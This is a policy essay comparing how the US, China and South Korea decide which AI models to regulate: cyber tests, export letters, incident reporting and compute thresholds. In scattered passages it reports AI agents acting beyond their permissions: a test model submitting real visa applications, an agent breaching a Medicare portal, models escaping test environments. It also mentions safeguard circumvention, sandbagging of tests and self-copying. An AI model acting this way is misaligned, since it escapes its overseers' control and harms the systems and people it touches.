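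The working group itself had ties to the AI safety world. Cuéllar later joined Anthropic. Of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and two have gone to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These moves came after the work and are not evidence of improper influence, but they make it hard to find anyone involved in California's law who had not read the safety researchers' proposals or worked with people who had. By 2025, a legislator without such contacts could also have learned of capability thresholds from the largest AI companies' publications.

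## The US federal government in 2026

State legislators wrote their rules before any model had clearly shown the dangers they addressed. By the spring of 2026, federal officials had an example in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find unreported software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defences after such models had exposed how weak those defences were.

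The officials who responded came mostly from intelligence, the military, the Treasury and export licensing. Their choice of triggers is therefore good evidence of what security officials do when a model has striking abilities, though by then they had also had years to read AI safety research.

### Executive Order 14409

An earlier draft of the order asked developers to give the government 90 days of access to advanced models before release. The signed version asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

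The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes that decision. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

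Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building reaches the threshold. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Both steps are voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Suppose a developer plans to let selected banks and power companies use a new model from 1 September, and to sell it to everyone from 1 October. It submits the model in July, and the model scores above the threshold. Government testers could then have access from 2 August, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release.

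The order contains no compute figure, so an evaluation determines which models it covers. Biden's order also had a definition based on capability, but a count of operations triggered its requirements.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Those above a classified score in cyber tests |
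| Who decides | The developer, by counting | The government, by testing |
| Earliest time to know | Before training | Once there is a model to test |
| What the developer does | Reports to the government, by law | Gives access for up to 30 days, by choice |
| Consequence of an alarming result | None specified | None specified |

A practical weakness of this trigger is that a model has no score if its developer never submits it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Officials could at least have used a compute threshold to identify which companies to approach. They may not have thought they needed one, since only a handful of companies were building such models and the White House was already talking to them.

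The order also has no escalation trigger, so the developer can still release the model whatever testers find during the 30 days. The order makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore treats a high-scoring model as useful for defence as well as dangerous.

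### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the framework itself was not classified, but that the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

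Lawmakers soon criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, as Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023. Under this scheme, a developer that knew the tests might train a model to score low and avoid the wait. But if the threshold is secret too, a company can't work out whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike.

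The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the government would be able to catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. The sentence that gives the director the decision follows directly from the one about the threshold and may not refer to individual models, but on either reading the agencies that wrote the test also judge the results.

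As a remedy, the federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently while officials keep the final decision. These centres already work for the agencies involved and don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. It also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none.

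### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models without using any of these mechanisms. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter immediately requires one company to have an export licence for particular transactions, even if no published rule covers them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows.

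This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours.

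Commerce relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

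Both grounds were questionable. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as not being an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

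The reported cause was that another American company had told senior officials about a demonstration in which researchers got round the models' safeguards and reached their unrestricted cyber abilities. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

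On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply that model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. By the end of the month one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive.

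Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to Epoch AI, so the control didn't keep the Fable line off the market for long. It isn't publicly clear whether Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, narrowed it or settled the dispute privately.

### Capability, incident or discretion

This was arguably a capability trigger, because Commerce would have had no reason to write the letter if the models had been bad at hacking. Sacks said the demonstration showed the "operability of a cyber weapon". But the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which it would have done if ability were the condition. Nor had anyone set a qualifying score, since the classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks.

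An incident explains the timing better, since Commerce acted after the demonstration rather than when Anthropic released the models. By Sacks's account, the government reasoned that a model this capable needs safeguards that work, and that if they fail, the developer must repair them or withdraw the model. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that nobody had written the condition down beforehand. Anthropic had no way to know which kind of failure would lead to the loss of a product, and there was no agreed test for whether this one was serious.

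The regulation gives officials discretion, because it applies when they find a risk unacceptable and doesn't require them to publish a standard. The government's relations with Anthropic were also bad. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the letter by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, but a published threshold would have made that easier to check.

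Commerce's exemptions for particular users are the strongest sign that it followed the logic of end-use controls, which export officials have applied for decades to decide who may have a product rather than what the product can do. If a capability or a broken safeguard had triggered the restriction, one would expect it to end when the model passed a new test. Officials acted in a hurry and used neither a compute threshold nor a capability evaluation.

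The letter also affected how developers treated the voluntary scheme. On the day of the exemptions, another developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process under Trump's order. The developer had just seen a competitor lose two products in an evening, so it may not have regarded the request as entirely optional.

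### Legislation as an alternative

Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch advanced models on and off, Congress should give it meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal, under which the government could block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This would make evaluation an escalation trigger, although a law would still have to define "unacceptable".

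The proposals described by the Congressional Research Service are less specific about consequences. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment, and security testing for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. As described, both proposals contain evaluation duties but not necessarily escalation triggers. Demands for testing before release also came from people concerned with discrimination, as the civil rights bill shows.

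The Commerce Department could act without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, they could publish a control in a temporary category for emerging technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security used that category for satellite-imagery software in 2020. For AI models, it could now use the NSA's score, though exporters can't comply with a secret threshold.

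### What the Super Intelligence Force requires

In the autumn the White House turned to incidents as a trigger, which requires neither measuring compute nor testing capabilities. AI agents had been breaking into outside systems, and companies decided for themselves when to tell anyone. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month before informing the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general inbox.

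In late September several of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord that committed them to layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's preferred term for AI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it.

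The Force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and fix them. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios report.

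The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that, according to a White House account of the meeting, members discussed no new laws or rules. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

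By November the Force seemed to prefer encouragement. At a meeting on the 12th, members discussed standards for AI developers and how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, reports that the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. The two accounts differ on whose reports the Force wanted to encourage, and the Reuters version is safer to rely on.

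As of early December, the Force demands incident reports from AI developers but has not announced a penalty for withholding them or a finished system for receiving them. Fischer and Presta found on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment. State laws do require reports of critical safety incidents, but they define these so narrowly that no breakout has clearly qualified yet. A federal trigger would need a definition that covers a model submitting visa forms but not every software error.

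Industrial safety and computer security also have reporting duties of this kind, through which officials learn about dangers from accidents and breaches. AI safety researchers invented neither these duties nor the is-informed letter.

### Graded computers in the 1980s

The NSA's role in Trump's order also has a precedent at the agency. In 1981 the Defense Department set up a centre there to judge whether commercial computers were secure enough for secret information. In 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book because of its cover, and the department issued a revised version in 1985.

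The criteria sorted systems into seven classes, from lowest to highest: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Class D was for systems that did not meet the standard for any higher class. A C2 system had to identify each user and record what they did. From B1 upwards, a system had to label information by its classification and stop users from reading anything above their clearance. For A1, the maker also had to verify the design with formal mathematical methods. Evaluators studied the design and documents, then attacked the system. For the B classes, they had to devise at least 15 tests of their own for ways to get round the system's protections.

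Companion guidance from 1985 tied the grade to a use. In outline, an official calculated

risk index = Rmax − Rmin

Here Rmax is a rating for the most sensitive data on the system and Rmin is a rating for the least trusted user's clearance. Top Secret data was rated 5 and a Secret clearance was rated 3. If people with only Secret clearance shared a computer that held Top Secret data, the index was 5 − 3 = 2, and the guidance called for a system of class B2 or better. If everyone had clearance for everything on the machine, the index was 0 and C2 was normally enough.

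About 40 years before Trump's order, security officials were making the use of software depend on the result of an evaluation. The centre both wrote the criteria and applied them, an arrangement the Federation of American Scientists now objects to. Around the end of the 1990s, the United States moved to an international standard, the Common Criteria, under which approved commercial laboratories do much of the testing.

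The 2026 benchmark measures how well a model can attack, and a high score brings scrutiny, whereas the Orange Book measured how well a system resisted attack, and a good grade gave a product access to a market. Evaluators in 1985 also knew what a system was for and could read its design. A language model's design doesn't reveal how well it can hack, so testers have to get the model to demonstrate that ability, as AI safety researchers had been learning to do since 2023.

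### Independent invention or borrowing

One reading of 2026 is that security officials arrived at an evaluation-based trigger on their own. They had a long tradition of graded tests, and an official who had never read a paper on AI safety could have watched Mythos find flaws and decided to test the next model before its release. The officials tested only for the danger their agencies already dealt with, and left out biological weapons and escape from human control, which Biden's order had included. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security, and compares covered frontier models to dual-use goods subject to export controls.

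There is more specific evidence of borrowing. Researchers had called such models "frontier" since at least *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023, and California's SB 1047 used the term "covered model". Early access for government testers also had a precedent in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST examine major new models before and after their release. NIST's US AI Safety Institute was responsible for this work, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, led its work on safety. In November 2024, the institute set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with the NSA and CISA among its members. The three companies that reviewed the draft framework in 2026 had all published their own frontier safety policies.

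The most direct forerunner of Trump's 2026 order is a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. It gave the NSA, in coordination with the AI Safety Institute, 120 days to develop rapid, classified tests of whether AI models could help with offensive cyber operations. The idea of an NSA cyber test therefore predates Trump's order by about 19 months and did not begin as a reaction to Mythos. The order added a threshold, so that the test result would decide which models the scheme covers.

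Security officials adopted this trigger late, after working with the people who had promoted it, so their choice isn't the independent case that would disprove the strong version of the historical claim. It also does little to confirm that version, because the Orange Book shows that the NSA had the general idea long before, and a secret government test of one narrow skill is roughly what the weak version predicts from officials working without the researchers.

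The events of 2026 fit the other half of the claim less well, that officials from these traditions would have written only input thresholds. Commerce still based its chip controls on processing performance, but in November it repealed the model-weight control that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. For the models themselves, the executive branch relied on a test score, a judgement about users and a demand for incident reports. Politics may explain some of this, since Trump had revoked Biden's order and was unlikely to revive its best-known threshold, but his security officials were still able to do without one.

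## China and South Korea as comparisons

In the United States and the European Union, AI safety researchers advised officials, sponsored bills or helped write codes of practice. Other influences were stronger in China and South Korea. China's internet regulators wanted to control what AI services tell the public, and South Korea's science ministry wanted to build up an industry. The two countries' rules give some idea of what governments write when AI safety researchers are not the main influence.

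### A trigger from internet control

Seven Chinese central government departments, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023 (Conventus Law, 2023). The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They do not cover research and development, or tools that companies use without offering them to the public.

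Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise society.

Chinese officials were using this trigger before ChatGPT was released, and later extended it to generative AI. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security ordered security assessments for forums, blogs, chat groups, livestreams and any other internet service with the same attributes. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows its users next, added the filing duty.

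The entry trigger is therefore a service's role in society, not an input metric or a test result. A chatbot open to the public needs an assessment even if it runs on a small model with 7 billion parameters, while a model a hundred times larger doesn't need one if the company that trained it uses it only to design its own products.

### The two-thousand-question test

The details of the assessment are in SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SAC/TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, circulated a draft in October 2023 and published the document the following February. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. The document became the basis for a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's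 *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others include disclosing someone else's trade secrets, defaming someone, and giving badly inaccurate answers in a sensitive service such as medical advice. Testers build three banks of questions and draw a random sample from each:

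| What the questions check | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

For the first check, people mark one sample and software marks another, and the model has to reach 90 per cent on both. The last check must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so that a developer can't pass with a model that won't discuss politics at all.

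A cautious chatbot could give 960 clean answers out of 1,000 and refuse 294 of the 300 forbidden questions, but still fail because it also refused 24 of the 300 permitted ones, or 8 per cent. The standard counts a model as non-compliant if it misses any one of these three requirements.

The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But it is also meant to support filing and testing, and regulators expect a provider to complete its assessment and filing before it opens a service to the public. The test therefore works as a condition of release, with pass marks that officials chose. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the American state laws has a pass mark of this kind. The Georgetown University translators of the agency's text thought it unclear how far officials could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely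 and replace their models so quickly.

### Forbidden content and dangerous ability

The Chinese test measures how a model responds to questions, and a refusal can be the correct response. Two models that both refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus therefore get the same mark, even if one could give accurate instructions to someone who got past its refusals and the other couldn't. A capability evaluation is supposed to detect that difference.

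In China, as under the Orange Book, a good score gives a product access to a market, but under a frontier safety policy it leads to restrictions.

Other Chinese documents address dangerous capabilities. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, was one of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings in areas including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That September the cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI safety framework. This official guidance discusses people losing control of AI and models spreading knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't make any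 legal duty depend on a test score.

The Shanghai framework clearly came from AI safety researchers, and its structure resembles that of the American companies' policies. The source of the official guidance is harder to trace, since Chinese security agencies have their own reasons to worry about weapons. Still, the order of events favours the weak version of the historical claim. Chinese regulators adopted a numerical test for AI models without much help from AI safety researchers, but they used it to check for the harms they had always policed. Detailed thresholds for dangerous abilities came later, from people in the safety field.

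The Chinese rules disprove the broader claim that any government without such researchers would have ended up basing its rules on compute. But they can't show what export-control or factory-safety officials would have done, because the Chinese officials came from neither tradition. Those officials had spent years regulating online speech, so they looked at a chatbot's audience and answers.

### South Korea's three conditions

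South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described the act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. That overstates the act's novelty, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's law since the start of January 2026.

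Part of South Korea's act depends on how people use AI. A system is "high-impact" if it is used in one of the listed areas, which include checking who qualifies for public services and assessing school pupils (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, CSET English translation, 2025). This is close to the European Commission's original approach of 2021. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) argues that the act first moved towards a European model partly because of the institutional incentives of the agency that led the work.

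Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act bases its safety duties on cumulative training compute and leaves the figure to a presidential decree, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The decree sets the figure at 10^26 operations and adds two conditions, which the software industry's trade group summarises in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The duties apply only if an AI meets the compute threshold, uses the most advanced technology, and carries a risk of serious, far-reaching effects on people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights. This was still the rule in mid-November 2026, when *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (Kim, 2026) compared it with other countries' laws.

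A company that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. Article 32 combines a duty to evaluate with a general duty to reduce risk, but it doesn't name a result that would trigger stricter duties.

Because a model must meet all three conditions, compute is more decisive in South Korea than in Europe. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough. In South Korea, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside Article 32 even if it can plan a biological attack. The other two conditions can only exempt models above the compute threshold. A very large model that only restores old films would probably be exempt because it poses no risk to life. Officials would have to judge this without a benchmark, since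 the conditions describe capability and risk only in words.

### Why 10^26

In its press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT said it took account of technical progress and regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S." standard, in setting the figure. An attached note lists the EU's threshold as 10^25 and California's as 10^26. The release contains no estimate of what a model trained with that much computing could do. Goodman and colleagues, by contrast, had tried to derive their ceiling for computer exports from the tasks an adversary might carry out.

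With two foreign figures to choose from, the ministry took the higher one. It didn't explain why, but the same release describes an approach that put promotion ahead of regulation, kept requirements to a minimum and suspended fines for at least a year. The higher figure suits that approach. If a Korean company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives

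6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The company would have to notify the European Commission if it sold the model in the EU, but it would have used only 12 per cent of the computing needed to trigger Article 32 in South Korea.

South Korean officials knew about capability thresholds, since their government had co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments. Knowing the researchers' ideas was therefore not enough to lead them to adopt an evaluation-based trigger.

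The South Korean case also weakens the link between compute thresholds and a particular professional background. The Ministry of Science and ICT mainly promotes research and industry, rather than handling export licensing or factory safety. It consulted the trade ministry and the nuclear safety commission, but mentions them when discussing how to avoid duplicate rules, not how it chose the threshold. Officials without training in export control can adopt a compute threshold from an existing foreign law.

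### How the figure is working out

Under a draft notice from the summer of 2026, developers must count all computing related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but may leave out computing that made "no substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, including 3 × 10^25 on an experiment that it abandoned. If it can exclude the experiment, its total falls to 9 × 10^25 and it has no duties under Article 32. BSA rightly complains that the notice doesn't define a substantial contribution, so even a compute threshold can end up depending on a judgement about capability.

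The trade group has a similar objection to the rule on modified models. If a company substantially modifies an AI so that it meets the conditions, the company takes on all the duties, including assessing training that somebody else carried out. A company that only fine-tuned the model may know very little about its original training data.

South Korea may yet change the threshold. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to review the act, and BSA, which takes part, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, had already criticised compute thresholds as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It also faulted the act for relying on paperwork instead of "performance-based oversight". That idea is much vaguer than a test for dangerous capabilities, but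 it came from people who wanted less regulation and were not AI safety researchers.

### Copying between countries

Biden's order, California's law and South Korea's decree all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the ministry in Seoul knew the American figure and cited it. The decree is therefore poor evidence of what South Korean officials would have written without a foreign text to draw on. The statistician Francis Galton raised the same problem in the late 1880s, when he objected to a study that compared customs across many societies. He pointed out that if one society had copied a custom from another, the two didn't count as independent cases.

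China's entry trigger is much better evidence, because officials wrote it in 2018, before any of the researchers' proposals for AI triggers discussed earlier, and took it from their own internet rules. The question test is less independent. Its first draft came out seven months after OpenAI described its red-team tests of GPT-4, and academics around the world had already published benchmarks for toxic and biased answers.

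The people who wrote the 2025 standard also had some contact with AI safety research. The State Administration for Market Regulation credits state institutes, universities and companies, including Huawei, DeepSeek, Fudan University and a research institute of the police ministry. Two of the named drafters, Yang Min and Pan Xudong, appear to be the Fudan researchers who reported in December 2024 that AI systems could copy themselves. Their study followed methods that OpenAI and Google had used to test their own models.

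These countries also differ in ways other than the influence of AI safety researchers. The Chinese government censors the press and the internet, and would probably have tested chatbots for forbidden content regardless of who advised it. South Korea wants foreign developers to offer their models there, which gives it a practical reason to use a compute threshold they already know.

California's legislators used the American compute threshold alone for their basic definition of a frontier model. South Korea's ministry adopted the same figure but also required advanced technology and a serious risk, which suggests that officials didn't think a large amount of computing was enough to make a model dangerous.

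## Whether measurement explains the pattern better than tradition

South Korea's science ministry, the EU's negotiators and California's legislators had little professional background in common, yet they all used training compute to decide which models to cover. One explanation is that the choice of trigger depends on what can be measured when a duty has to start. Officials who want notice of a training run will count operations, because there is no model to test yet. Officials who decide whether a company may release a finished model can test it. If this explanation is right, the drafters' professional backgrounds matter much less than the historical claim implies.

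### Why compute suits the first decision

Heim and Koessler make the most complete argument for using compute first, and they begin with timing. Some precautions, such as security against theft of the model's weights during training, must be in place before the run starts. At that point the developer will already have estimated how much compute the run will use, but it can only guess what the model will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that a capability trigger would be more direct, but points out that governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release.

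Counting operations also takes little effort, and outsiders can check the count. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model design. To check a test result, an official needs access to the model and the skill to test it again. A compute count is also harder for developers to manipulate than a test result. With a given training method, a company that uses less compute gets a worse model, but it might train a model to fail one particular test with little loss of other abilities.

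The weakness of compute as a measure is its indirect link to danger. More compute lowers a model's loss, or its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties based on it should be, so they would use compute only as a first filter. They accept that it can also justify some early security measures, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

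Koessler and colleagues add risk thresholds and give each kind of threshold a job:

| Threshold | Job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Pick out models for scrutiny and early precautions | Far removed from harm |
| Capability | Decide when a developer needs more safeguards, or must pause | Harder to measure than compute |
| Risk | Help decide where to set the capability thresholds | Estimates are still unreliable |

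A hypothetical example shows how a risk threshold could help set a capability threshold. A regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. Analysts think that two people a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, since 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001, and the capability threshold is the level of help that would raise it by that much. If 20 people would try, the permitted increase is a tenth as large, and nobody knows whether 2 or 20 is closer. Regulators care most about risk, but they can estimate it only late and badly. They can know compute early and fairly exactly, although it is a much weaker indicator of harm.

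### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Better data, new designs and improvements after the main training run let small models do what only large ones could before. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years.

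Some of Hooker's comparisons overstate the gap in compute because they count parameters instead of operations. Falcon 180B did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B, only about a fivefold difference. The model trained with less compute still did better, which supports Hooker's argument.

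She also objects to the count itself. Two models with the same compute get the same treatment even if only one is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A product can combine several models that are each below the limit. Under Biden's order, a developer could have avoided the lower limit for biological models by keeping biological data just under half of the total. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that limit sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors.

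Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of the case written for policymakers, contrasts compute with measures such as birth weight, which have a clear relationship to harm. That standard is stricter than the one European law applies to chlorine, for which it has set thresholds in tonnes for decades even though deaths per tonne vary enormously.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the limited role a compute threshold should play. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that if a threshold only requires registration, covering a harmless model creates just some unnecessary paperwork. It also argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

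These replies address harmless models above the threshold but do much less about dangerous models below it, because the later, better stage of the process never happens if nobody has to test the model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds make this worse by giving developers another reason to use less compute. That incentive is probably small compared with the money developers save by training efficiently, but efficient models fall below the threshold either way.

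Hooker proposes replacing the fixed figure with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of the year's models, and replacing compute alone with an index of several measures. Both would be hard to apply before training, because a developer can't yet tell where its model will rank among models that competitors haven't released, and an index that includes performance needs a finished model.

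### Strong models below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much a compute threshold can miss. It activates 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. It is also less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 beat on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, instead of only the active ones, would wrongly put its training compute at about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold.

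In 2024 Transformer defended compute thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. By the end of 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

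The word "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. If so, the threshold would have covered the models that most alarmed US officials and missed many of the others.

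Estimates of how quickly developers are becoming more efficient vary widely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research implying that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take 10^25 in about two years at the low end of that range and in about seven months at the high end. A legislature that reviews its threshold once a year might keep up with the slow rate but not the fast one.

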